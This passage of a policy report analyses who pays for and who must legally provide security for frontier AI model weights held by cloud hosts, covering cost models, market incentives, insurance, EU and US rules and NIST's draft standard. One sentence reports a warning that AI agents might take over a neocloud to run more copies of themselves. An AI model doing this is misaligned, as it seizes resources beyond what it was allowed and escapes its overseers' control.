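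Users pay part of the cost through the developer's prices. If computing makes up an illustrative 40 percent of the price of an answer, a 13 percent rise in computing costs adds about 5 percent to that price. A developer that sells flat monthly subscriptions might lower usage limits instead of raising the price, which customers may find harder to notice.

### Help from governments

Customers are unlikely to pay the full cost of protecting an AI company's model weights from a foreign state, because much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. Gekker and colleagues propose public investment in measures that companies "cannot justify commercially". The experts they consulted ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth in importance among ways to improve AI security. Gekker and colleagues disclose that such partnerships could expand the market for Irregular, which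 employs some of them.

Governments could also help without paying directly. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. Cheaper power would be worth most to large sites, because power costs grow with every chip. An exemption could be worth more if it allowed a site to open months earlier. Someone would have to check that the company had reached the required level before it received either reward, and local residents might object to both.

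Experience with FedRAMP shows that buyers who want a cloud service can still be reluctant to pay for its security. A provider needs a federal agency to sponsor its application unless a joint government board selects the provider. Agencies estimated that sponsoring a service cost them between $12,000 and $706,000. Four providers told the Government Accountability Office that they had trouble finding a sponsor because agencies wanted to use the service but not take on the cost and work of approving it. An agency that waits can use the service after another agency has paid for the first review. AI developers have a similar reason to wait, because a provider that builds a secure site for one developer can later offer the design to that developer's rivals.

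### Building security in or adding it later

The timing of these costs matters because so much construction is under way. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that US data center operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent from 2022 to 2024. It describes plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI data centers. On a site that costs $25 billion to $30 billion, each additional 1 percent for security adds $250 million to $300 million. A hyperscaler can afford that, but the sum is large enough for its managers to ask whether the spending can wait.

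IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to add at the design stage, and that some can't be added later. Its summary gives no figure for the saving, but FedRAMP provides some evidence. Eight of the providers in the Government Accountability Office's study said that adapting their services was expensive and slow. Several had to rebuild parts of systems they had designed for commercial customers. Two had to change how they encrypted data. Four had to run a second copy of certain functions, such as scanning for software flaws, inside the government version of the service.

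The provider can also lose rent when it adds shielding to a working data center. Workers can't easily shield a hall full of running chips, so the provider may have to empty it first. At AWS's listed H100 price, closing a site with 100,000 chips for 30 days would give up about $370 million in rent, enough to cover about 18 years of security at the illustrative $20 million a year. The provider could reduce the loss by working on one hall at a time or waiting until it replaces the chips anyway, but either would leave the site less secure for longer.

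Building everything in immediately can also waste money, since a site may never hold a model that needs the protection. Suppose shielding costs $100 million during construction and $500 million afterwards, including lost rent. Ignoring interest, the provider should include it from the start if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance of needing it:

100 / 500 = 0.20

These figures are illustrative, but they support doing work early if it is cheap during construction and very expensive later. During construction, a provider can leave room for a second security entrance, separate the network cables, and make the floors strong enough for shielded racks, then wait to buy the racks and hire the guards until a customer needs them. It can't delay choosing chips in the same way, because chipmakers take years to add security features.

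If the design work for even this modest preparation delays a 100,000-chip site by a month, the provider loses the same $370 million in rent as it would by closing the site for a month later. A provider that expects to need the shielding should therefore finish the design before construction starts, while the site is still waiting for permits or a power connection. A shortage of specialist builders may also cause delays. According to Area Development, US defense contractors have to upgrade their own secure rooms to meet updated rules, generally within four to five years, so they will compete with data center companies for the same builders.

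Providers also have to guess what future customers and regulators will ask for. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* reports that NIST released only the initial public draft of its analysis in August 2026, when providers were already building at record speed. A company that spends heavily now may find the final standard requires something different. Separate cable routes and spare floor space are a safer investment than equipment built to a draft, because they would be useful under almost any standard.

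## Does better security win a provider customers?

So far, some customers have refused hosts they consider unsafe, but there is little evidence that security affects their choice among hosts they find acceptable. A provider that builds strong protection before anyone requires it has to earn the money back from customers, who might pay more for a safer host or choose it over a rival that charges the same. If enough customers did so, governments could leave much of the work of protecting weights to the market.

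### Why customers might reward it

Developers of dangerous models need hosts they can trust, and some buyers have begun to check providers' security. AI companies' security chiefs now join contract negotiations, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) by Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests and rates companies that rent out AI chips. The researchers link the change to the growing number of suppliers, each with subcontractors that someone has to vet.

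Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, said he had turned neoclouds away and found only one that separated its customers well enough to be considered for Databricks' own customers, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reported in November 2026. He said some supposedly leading neoclouds didn't understand the basics of separating customers or guarding a data center. The neocloud Nebius had told its shareholders that month that Databricks chose it for AI research after a "rigorous evaluation". It is unclear whether Nebius is the company Wendell meant, but several competitors clearly lost a chance at Databricks' business because of poor security.

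Governments also pay for assurance that a provider is secure. A provider with approval to handle secret data can bid for work that most of its rivals can't, even if it charges only slightly more for its government regions.

A neocloud that depends on a few tenants has a lot to lose if a theft of model weights becomes public. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs NBIS vs IREN* reports that IREN, a former bitcoin miner, has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft, an average of $1.94 billion a year. IREN's AI cloud revenue in its latest quarter was $200 million. If Microsoft cancelled, IREN would lose one of the biggest contracts behind its expansion. Whether Microsoft could cancel after a theft would depend on the contract, and if it did, it would have to find the chips elsewhere.

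Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich argue in their IAPS report on data center security that a recognized standard would let companies prove to customers, insurers and investors how secure they are. Without one, a provider can spend a lot on security and still look much like a competitor that didn't.

### Paying for something buyers can't see

Suppose half of all hosts are secure, and a developer would pay an extra $40 million for a secure one but can't tell which they are. The developer will then offer any host at most $20 million extra. If good security costs $30 million, a secure host loses $10 million by providing it and has a reason to cut its security spending. Once secure hosts cut back, developers have no reason to offer any extra. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

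In the same invented example, a trustworthy certificate costing $2 million would let the secure host charge the full $40 million and keep $8 million. This works only if an insecure host cannot get the same certificate, so an audit that mainly checks paperwork would not help much. No security standard existed specifically for AI data centers when Grunewald and Brass Gershovich wrote. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) have since drafted recommendations for NIST in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, but a provider cannot yet be certified against them.

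Buyers of cloud services also lack information about security flaws. Providers don't disclose every flaw they can fix without customers' help, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. In 2024, Microsoft and Google promised to publish the critical ones, but they decide which flaws count as critical. A buyer who compares clouds by the number of published flaws could therefore penalize the provider that discloses more.

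Customers may not know who else uses the data center either. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same commercial data centers, a risk that they say has gone "virtually unnoticed". One tenant's staff, with legitimate access to the building, could plant a device near another tenant's servers.

SemiAnalysis' tests suggest that even expert buyers can misjudge a host. Between April and July 2026, its staff tested 25 providers in depth and found serious gaps at several of them. Nanos and colleagues report that they could see information about other customers, including banks, AI developers and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The agency may have used the provider only for unimportant work, but it may also have wrongly assumed that other customers couldn't see its activity.

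The largest developers can protect themselves better than most customers can. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole machines without the provider's software and trust as little of the provider's system as possible. They generally limit the provider's operators to read-only access. This reduces what a provider can sell them, because a developer that supplies its own software protections needs the provider mainly for things like guarded buildings and honest technicians, which are difficult for an outsider to judge.

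### Chips and delivery dates come first

Buyers who can judge security may still give it lower priority when chips are scarce. The Atlantic Council warns that organizations may do this to get computing power quickly. Five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in April 2026, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI figures in The Daily Upside's *Neocloud Competition Heats Up As Nebius’ Market Value Rivals Coreweave’s*. Some researchers at Google had to wait for access to the company's own chips.

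When capacity is this scarce, a provider can fill its data centers even if its security is poor, and may have no room for the customers that better security would attract. CoreWeave, the largest independent neocloud, had $133 billion of future orders in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*, or about nine years of sales at its latest quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion. Better security could help CoreWeave charge more, but it would not bring in many more customers until the company had built more data centers.

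Late delivery can lose a provider a contract. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week* reports that Microsoft pulled out of a UK data center deal with the neocloud Nscale after power problems delayed the site. No developer seems to have publicly left a host over security. In theCUBE's interview *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, which also covers the security gaps, Nanos calls speed and rapid delivery non-negotiable for neoclouds.

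Haste can make a site less secure. One provider told SemiAnalysis that it had left out a network security key because it was rushing to hand over machines to a company that had come to test them. A customer impatient for chips might get no more care than that company did.

A large customer can get changes made even in a shortage. Asianet Newsable attributes part of a delay at IREN to a network upgrade that Microsoft requested after IREN had handed over an earlier site. Nothing suggests the upgrade was for security, but the request shows that a large customer will sometimes accept later delivery to get the design it wants. A developer could use the same bargaining power to demand better protection for its model weights.

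### How much each party would spend

Even if buyers could see how secure a provider was, it might spend less on security than they wanted, because most of the loss from a theft would fall on others. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich expect private companies to underinvest for this reason. A company whose security fails does not bear the damage to national security or to its competitors.

A standard model shows how large the gap could be. In Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, a company decides how much to spend on extra security, *z*, when a successful attack would cost it *L*. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v*. With it, in one version of the model, the probability falls to

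*v* / (*αz* + 1)

Here *α* measures how much protection each dollar buys. Suppose an attack is certain, *v* is 5 percent and *α* is 1 per $10 million. The first $10 million then halves the chance of theft to 2.5 percent, and the next $10 million reduces it to about 1.7 percent, so each additional dollar helps less than the last.

The company wants to minimize its expected loss plus its spending, *vL*/(*αz* + 1) + *z*. It should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar, which gives

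*z*\* = (√(*vαL*) − 1) / *α*

If the result is negative, the company spends nothing.

| Who decides | Loss from a theft | Best extra spending | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, liable for part of the loss | $100 million | Nothing | 5% |
| Developer | $5 billion | $40 million | 1% |
| Society | $50 billion | About $148 million | 0.3% |

All these inputs are invented, so the results illustrate the gap but are not estimates of what anyone should spend. The provider spends nothing because its first dollar would save it only 50 cents. With these inputs, extra security pays for itself only if the loss is above $200 million.

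The developer can pay the provider to improve its security. Spending $40 million lowers the developer's expected loss from $250 million to $50 million, so the developer could cover the whole cost and still be $160 million better off. A provider with low liability can therefore still have good security, as long as the developer can check that the provider did the work.

But the developer will not spend the $148 million on security that society would want. Each dollar beyond $40 million saves the developer less than a dollar, although the first of those dollars would still save society about $10. The people who benefit from that extra protection are not part of the contract, so someone else, most likely a government, would have to pay for it or require it.

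Paying for better security also works less well when a developer uses several hosts. A thief who can choose will look for the weakest host, so the developer gains little by paying for more security at the host that is already the most secure. In some economic models, companies facing targeted attacks overspend on security because each tries to be a harder target than its neighbors. That may protect an individual company, but it doesn't help the developer if the thief moves to another host with the same weights.

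Gordon and Loeb did not design the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. A decision-maker facing a catastrophe would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, so $148 million is probably too low even if the other inputs are right. Some later models, in which the attacker also adapts, lead to higher recommended spending too. Gordon and Loeb also assume that a company can add security in small steps, whereas a provider has to buy a shielded building all at once.

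Their best-known result is that a company should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss on extra security. In this example, the developer spends 16 percent and society about 6 percent. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language guide to the model, describes an extension that applies the same limit to the combined losses of the company and everyone else. It also notes that the limit doesn't hold for every possible relationship between spending and risk. A company has no set procedure for estimating how much protection its spending will buy. It also has very little experience to go on for hosted weights, since nobody is publicly known to have stolen them from a cloud provider.

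### What a theft would cost the provider

The provider's $100 million liability in the example depends on its contract. Standard cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year. The largest developers negotiate their own terms, which are not public. If a developer paid $1 billion a year and had such a cap, the provider could owe up to $1 billion, and in the model it would spend about $12 million on extra security.

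This applies only if the developer could win its claim against the provider. The provider and the developer share responsibility for security, so after a theft each could blame the other. The developer would have to show that the thief got in through the provider's part of the system, but the provider would hold many of the relevant logs.

A provider's promise of compensation is also worth little if the provider goes bankrupt, and an owner who expects bankruptcy anyway has less reason to prevent a theft. Some of CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar in autumn 2026, a level investors associate with financial strain, according to Asianet Newsable. Industry executives expected only seven to ten of the hundreds of neoclouds to survive.

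Losing customers could matter more to a healthy provider than paying compensation. Suppose a theft would cost it $100 million in damages and $1.7 billion in lost profit from tenants who leave. Its total loss would be $1.8 billion, so it would spend $20 million on extra security, half of what the developer wants.

This assumes everyone finds out which provider lost the weights. If people could trace only one theft in nine to the provider, its average loss per theft would be $200 million, and it would again spend nothing. Tracing a theft could be hard when several hosts hold the same model.

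Companies also have some choice about what they disclose. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that OpenAI did not report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. They want AI companies to tell governments about incidents and near misses, and think this could also push companies to improve in order to protect their reputations.

### Could insurers reward good security?

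An insurer could charge secure hosts less. In the example, a premium equal to the developer's expected loss would fall from $250 million to $50 million after the extra spending. That $200 million discount would far exceed the $40 million cost of the security. The insurer would have to verify that the protection existed, which is another reason Grunewald and Brass Gershovich want a standard.

The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, says insurers influence their clients' security in other industries. It describes a cycle in which insurers advise clients, better security reduces claims, and clients with better security can get better terms. It also says market conditions may weaken that influence.

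This would be harder to arrange for model weights because insurers have no record of past thefts to use in setting premiums. A single flaw at a large cloud provider could also affect many clients at once. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, describes that problem for cyber insurance in general and notes that use of cyber insurance has not kept up with the growth in risk.

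Insurers also have limited capacity. S&P Global expects them to be unable to fully insure the largest data center projects, which are worth $20 billion to $30 billion each. That estimate is for whole projects, not stolen weights, but an insurer that struggles to cover a data center may not want to add a possible $5 billion claim for the theft of model weights stored there.

### Did Microsoft lose business?

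Microsoft is a rare test case for whether customers punish a cloud company for poor security. In 2023, Chinese spies breached Microsoft's cloud and got into customers' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major incidents, published a highly critical report on the breach in 2024.

Any loss of cloud business seems to have been too small to show. In August 2026, Microsoft's Azure was growing faster than analysts expected, as were AWS and Google Cloud, according to Asianet Newsable. In November 2025, well after the report came out, Anthropic agreed to let Microsoft host Claude. Anthropic would probably have refused if the breach had made Microsoft unacceptable to developers that care about security.

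The evidence has limits. Azure might have grown even faster without the breach, and a boom in demand for AI could easily have offset the loss of some customers. A company that has used Microsoft's software for years can't quickly move its email and documents elsewhere. A developer might also have decided that a flaw in an email system was weak evidence about the security of Microsoft's AI servers, or that Microsoft had improved since.

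The main visible pressure came from the government. The board recommended that cloud companies disclose more of their flaws, and in the same year Microsoft and Google promised to publish critical ones. The Atlantic Council considers their disclosures incomplete. The US government dissolved the board in early 2025, so buyers can no longer rely on it to investigate future breaches.

### Where developers rent

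Developers' contracts suggest that security rarely decides which host they choose. Anthropic uses all three of the largest clouds. Nanos and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that rent from neoclouds. CoreWeave claimed in a September 2026 press release that nine of the ten leading model developers were its customers.

Anthropic is adding cloud providers with uneven security, even though it expects this to make its weights harder to protect. A developer that put security first would keep its weights with only the safest one or two providers. Anthropic seems to consider the extra computing power worth the risk.

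A more favorable explanation is that a developer may keep its best model with hosts it trusts and give the others early experiments or smaller models, or that it may have checked every host and found them all secure enough. Developers publish too little about their arrangements for outsiders to tell. In either case, a less secure provider can still win a large contract.

### Ratings and advertising

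SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX rating gives buyers an independent assessment of companies that rent out AI chips. It covers ten criteria, including security, storage, networking, reliability, price and availability. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* says CoreWeave, the only provider with the top rating, "commands a pricing premium". But customers could be paying that premium because of CoreWeave's strengths on the other criteria, and paying nothing extra for its security.

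An overall rating can also hide weak points. Azure has SemiAnalysis' second-highest rating, Gold, but Nanos and colleagues found outdated NVIDIA software on Azure. Its results also differed between two environments, so a buyer would need to know which one it was getting.

SemiAnalysis's cloud ratings do not seem to predict where frontier developers go. The first edition, in 2025, put AWS in the third of five tiers and Google Cloud in the fourth, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* (2025). A year later, Anthropic signed very large deals with Amazon and Google. This is only weak evidence that developers ignore security, because the ratings are designed for the average business customer, according to CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*, while Anthropic mostly rents Amazon's and Google's own chips under special contracts.

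Publishing test results seems to change how providers behave. When some providers were slow to respond, SemiAnalysis warned their customers and investors, and it says that within 90 days every provider had dealt with the problems its tests found. This suggests that customers care about a specific security problem once someone tells them about it. But SemiAnalysis has an interest in showing that its tests are useful, and it checked some of the fixes only by asking the providers.

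In April 2026, one provider's marketing staff twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about other customers' machines being visible on the network, saying it could harm the brand. The provider's engineers had already fixed the problem by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence. The provider evidently thought a bad report could drive customers away, but removing or softening the sentence would also have protected its brand.

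Neoclouds rarely pay outsiders who report security flaws, though a program that does so is one of the cheapest public signs of good security. Many software companies have one, and Google's cloud program paid out about $3.6 million in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Together is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know of with such a program. More neoclouds would probably have one if they expected customers to reward it. AWS doesn't pay for reports either, and it has kept Anthropic's business.

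Providers' advertising treats security as one strength among several. In a November 2025 press release about its rating, CoreWeave listed "robust security" along with price, expertise and reliability. Its September 2026 release promoted performance, reliability and scale and did not mention security. Less than four weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had published its criticism of neoclouds, which CoreWeave could have used to set itself apart from its rivals. Fluidstack, which hosts AI developers and whose security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, mentioned security among the rating's criteria but stressed how fast it builds.

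A few press releases do not show what salespeople say in private, and CoreWeave and Nebius do describe their protections elsewhere. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* covered those protections after OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that AI agents might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. CoreWeave pointed to its encryption and access controls, and Nebius had brought in the security company CrowdStrike. A large customer would expect these common protections anyway.

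### Selling point or entry requirement

Security is a selling point if each improvement over a rival wins a provider more customers or lets it charge more. It is an entry requirement if customers reject every host below a certain level but don't reward hosts for exceeding it. In that case, a provider will spend enough to reach that level, then put its money into chips, power and faster delivery.

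Most of the evidence is consistent with customers treating security as an entry requirement. Blocks and Files reports that the lowest-rated companies in the first ClusterMAX edition lacked even basic security certificates. It also quotes SemiAnalysis saying that large businesses rent mainly from hyperscalers and CoreWeave and rarely from newer neoclouds. Wendell excluded neoclouds that failed his check, but did not say he would pay more for one that passed it by a wide margin.

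The requirement can still improve security if it is high enough. If every major developer demanded SL3 from its hosts, providers would have to reach SL3 to compete for those contracts, even if they couldn't charge extra for it. If only one developer demanded SL3, it would have fewer hosts to choose from and might have to wait longer for chips.

A provider has little reason to go far beyond the required security unless a particular customer pays for it. A developer or government agency that needs SL4 or SL5 would have to commit to a dedicated site before the provider builds it. Security could decide which provider gets that contract, because very few could offer those levels. But the provider could not count on recovering the cost from other customers, who may be satisfied with much less.

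## What do laws and standards require of the host?

Most laws on frontier AI put the duty to protect weights on the company that trained the model. A company that only stores and runs someone else's model must meet the terms of its contract and follow general cybersecurity rules that don't mention weights. A law could instead set the same minimum security for every host, so that no developer has to bargain for it alone.

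### Europe's AI Act and code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. By default, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty falls on the model's "provider", which in the act means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude even when Amazon runs it on Bedrock.

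The physical infrastructure is often in a rented building, so a developer can't comply by securing only its own offices. It also has to get the right protection from its host.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a more detailed chapter on safety and security. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. A signatory must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. It must also keep a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies, and use confidential computing where appropriate. Only staff who need access may enter the data centers, and someone must regularly search them for intruders and unauthorized devices. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

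In a rented data center, the host has to do much of this work, so the developer must require it in the contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code as developers of their own models, so it doesn't bind them when they host another company's model.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission sends information requests under these powers to the developer. If the Commission wanted to know who had entered an Amazon server hall, it would ask Anthropic, which knows only what Amazon tells it.

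Another EU law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, does bind hosts directly. Cloud and data center companies must manage their cyber risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. National regulators can inspect large cloud companies without waiting for a breach. But the directive doesn't mention model weights, so a regulator could inspect a host's passwords and backups without asking where it stores the weights.

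### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes substantially the same core requirements in all three states it covers.

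Under this wording, the developer has to cover both groups, so it doesn't matter whether a host's technician counts as an insider. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could honestly describe weak security and still meet this requirement. But its published promises do become binding. In Illinois, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If Anthropic's framework promised a certain standard at every host, a dispute like the one Habryka started could become a legal case.

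The word "unreleased" is less clear. It could mean weights that the developer has never published for download, which would include those of Claude and most other hosted models. Or it could mean the weights of a model that has not yet launched, and then the duty would end just as the developer starts sending copies to more hosts. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased". The first reading fits the purpose better, since thieves can also steal weights after launch. The EU code avoids the problem because its protections apply until the weights are public or the developer has securely deleted them.

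None of the three laws makes a company responsible for weights just because it holds them. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model or starts its training. New York's definition also depends on training, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Google is a frontier developer because it trains Gemini, but the Illinois law requires a framework only for a developer's own models, so it would not cover Google's hosting of Claude. A neocloud that trains no frontier models has no duties under these laws.

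Only Illinois requires regular outside checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must get all the materials it reasonably needs. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor can see a host's logs only if the developer can obtain them, so developers have a reason to add audit rights to their hosting contracts during 2027.

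Fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three states count a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion.

### Defense contracts and export rules

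The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 comes closest to requiring hosts to secure model weights. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, including the model weights, and to apply them to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. The department must choose the specific controls and put them into its contracts before a host has to follow them.

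These requirements would probably protect only copies used for the department's work, not copies of the same model in ordinary commercial regions.

An export rule from January 2025 would have gone further by restricting exports of the most advanced closed weights and making permission to store them abroad depend on the data center's security. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

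The replacement requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100s provide. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also puts obligations on data center operators, including foreign ones. The government is therefore willing to regulate hosts directly, but this rule controls who rents the chips, not how well hosts protect other customers' weights. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand the department's authority, so a similar rule for weights could face a legal challenge.

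| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires for weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer | Adequate protection, including of the physical infrastructure | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | A register of copies, encryption, restricted access to sites | European Commission |
| EU NIS2 directive | Host | Nothing specific | National regulators |
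| California SB 53 | Large developer | A published description of its protections, which it must follow | The state can seek penalties; no required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer | Much the same as California | The state can seek penalties; no required audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developer | Much the same as California | An outside auditor every year from 2028 |
| US defense act, section 1513 | Defense contractors, including hosts | Protection that the Defense Department must specify | Depends on the department's rules |
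| US export rule, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data center operators | Nothing | Commerce Department |

### Who has to report a theft

In Illinois and California, the theft of model weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a technician at an American neocloud copied a frontier model's weights and sold them, the developer would not have to report the theft in either state until the stolen model had killed or injured someone. By then, the buyer might have made many copies.

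A developer must report an incident in which someone is hurt within 72 hours in Illinois and 15 days in California. The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe the incident occurred. The neocloud may have found the evidence weeks earlier, but none of the state laws requires it to tell the developer. It has to do so only if its contract with the developer says so.

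Other reporting rules may not require a host to disclose the theft of model weights. American data breach laws mostly protect personal information, which weights are not meant to contain. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident that it considers material to investors, but a large host might decide that the theft of one customer's weights is not material.

Europe's rules would work better. A developer that signed the code of practice must report a theft of its weights within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has suffered harm. If the neocloud were in Europe, it would probably have to send its own warning within 24 hours under NIS2. The authorities could then compare the two companies' accounts.

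### What existing certificates miss

A developer checking a potential host often starts with the host's certificates. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, and ISO 27001 certifies that a company manages information security systematically. FAI reviewed both, along with several NIST standards, and found that none of the most widely used standards was designed for AI training, though it considers many of their controls essential.

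These standards don't identify weights as critical data. They also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that the run can resume after a failure. An auditor could confirm that a host protects everything on its list of sensitive files without noticing that the list leaves out checkpoints.

The standards are also written for companies that can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves the network. In an AI data center, most traffic flows between chips, over fast links that have no inspection point. Monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up. The standards have no common term for the theft of weights, so a host may have no plan for responding to it.

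FedRAMP is meant to protect federal agencies' data in the cloud. A provider's approval for a government region is therefore weak evidence about the security of the commercial region where it stores a developer's weights.

Until a dedicated standard exists, FAI recommends starting with NIST's strictest general set of controls and documenting where AI hardware needs different controls. RAND built its SL3 controls in a similar way.

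### What NIST's draft covers

SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, is NIST's first step toward a standard for AI data centers. NIST took public comments on it from July 27 to September 25, 2026. Private companies can choose whether to use the final version.

Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into four zones. The computing zone contains the AI chips, and the storage zone holds the data and models. The access zone receives users' requests and connects to outside systems, and administrators control everything from the management zone. This division helps a developer ask a host specific questions, such as who in the management zone can reach the machines that hold the developer's weights.

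Some of the most serious threats are in software that runs beneath the operating system. Servers contain a small separate processor, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. An attacker who takes it over can change how the server starts up. Malicious code at this level can survive a reinstalled operating system or a new hard drive. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that if a host doesn't properly clear a chip's memory between customers, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

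They also describe a "trust dilemma" among the same three parties that Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish. In it, operators have to protect the site from malicious customers, but protecting the weights is still the owner's concern, even though the operator controls the machines.

The recommendations are general and include better logging, confidential computing, human approval for critical actions, and continuous checks on every user and device, even those already inside the network. Guo and Tomlinson mention that operators of some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but they don't suggest a rate. They leave buildings, power and cooling systems, staff and suppliers to a separate project, so the draft omits most of the ways a technician could steal weights in person.

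### Lessons from other industries

Other industries have had security rules for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, electricity, payment cards and government contractors, and draws on interviews with 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. It concludes that a system of security rules needs an organization with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, reliable checks and effective enforcement.

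NERC, the electricity industry's reliability body, ran a voluntary system for years, and some companies didn't fully follow the standards. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress gave NERC the power to punish violations. One careless utility could put the whole grid at risk, much as one careless host can expose a model that several others protect well.

Checks can also be too weak. The number of investigators enforcing US health privacy rules fell by 30 percent from 2010 to 2023, dropping to just 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. A 2024 federal review found that audits under these rules were too narrow to properly assess how well organizations protected electronic records. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools that auditors used missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates.

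Mitch and colleagues could not determine which system produces the best security, because companies publish too little about their results. They also wrote for developers, not hosts. Their comparison is still relevant to hosting because it points to a difference in who is responsible for security. The chemical rules covered companies that made, stored or transported dangerous chemicals, and nuclear rules bind the plant's operator, so the company that has the dangerous material is responsible for guarding it. Under the state AI laws, the company that made the model remains responsible wherever the weights are.

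US health privacy law once had a similar gap because it bound most contractors of hospitals and insurers only through their contracts. Congress changed this in 2009, and contractors now face penalties directly. The government has since said that the rules cover a cloud company even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. Lawmakers could treat hosts of frontier weights the same way.

### Proposals for stronger rules

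The most demanding option in Mitch and colleagues' report is a mandatory standard. Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department, which would assign developers of high-risk models to different levels. Developers would submit security plans and undergo inspections and simulated attacks by government hackers. Violations could bring fines or a suspension of operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide the most security and impose the highest costs. For hosted models, it would work best if inspectors could also enter the host's data centers.

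Critics could argue from the payment card scans that companies learn to pass the test instead of improving their security. Simulated attacks reduce this problem because they test directly whether the testers can reach the weights. Inspectors would still have to choose which sites to attack, and a host that knew they were coming could prepare one site especially well.

Mandatory rules could also favor the largest providers. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements may keep smaller companies out of the market, and the fixed costs of guards and vetting are much higher per chip at a small site. Lawmakers could limit the rules to hosts that store frontier weights, so a small neocloud could keep serving other customers at no extra cost. But it might lose the chance to work for the leading developers, who would then have fewer places to rent chips during a shortage. These are real drawbacks,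 although the rule is meant to keep weights out of poorly protected sites.

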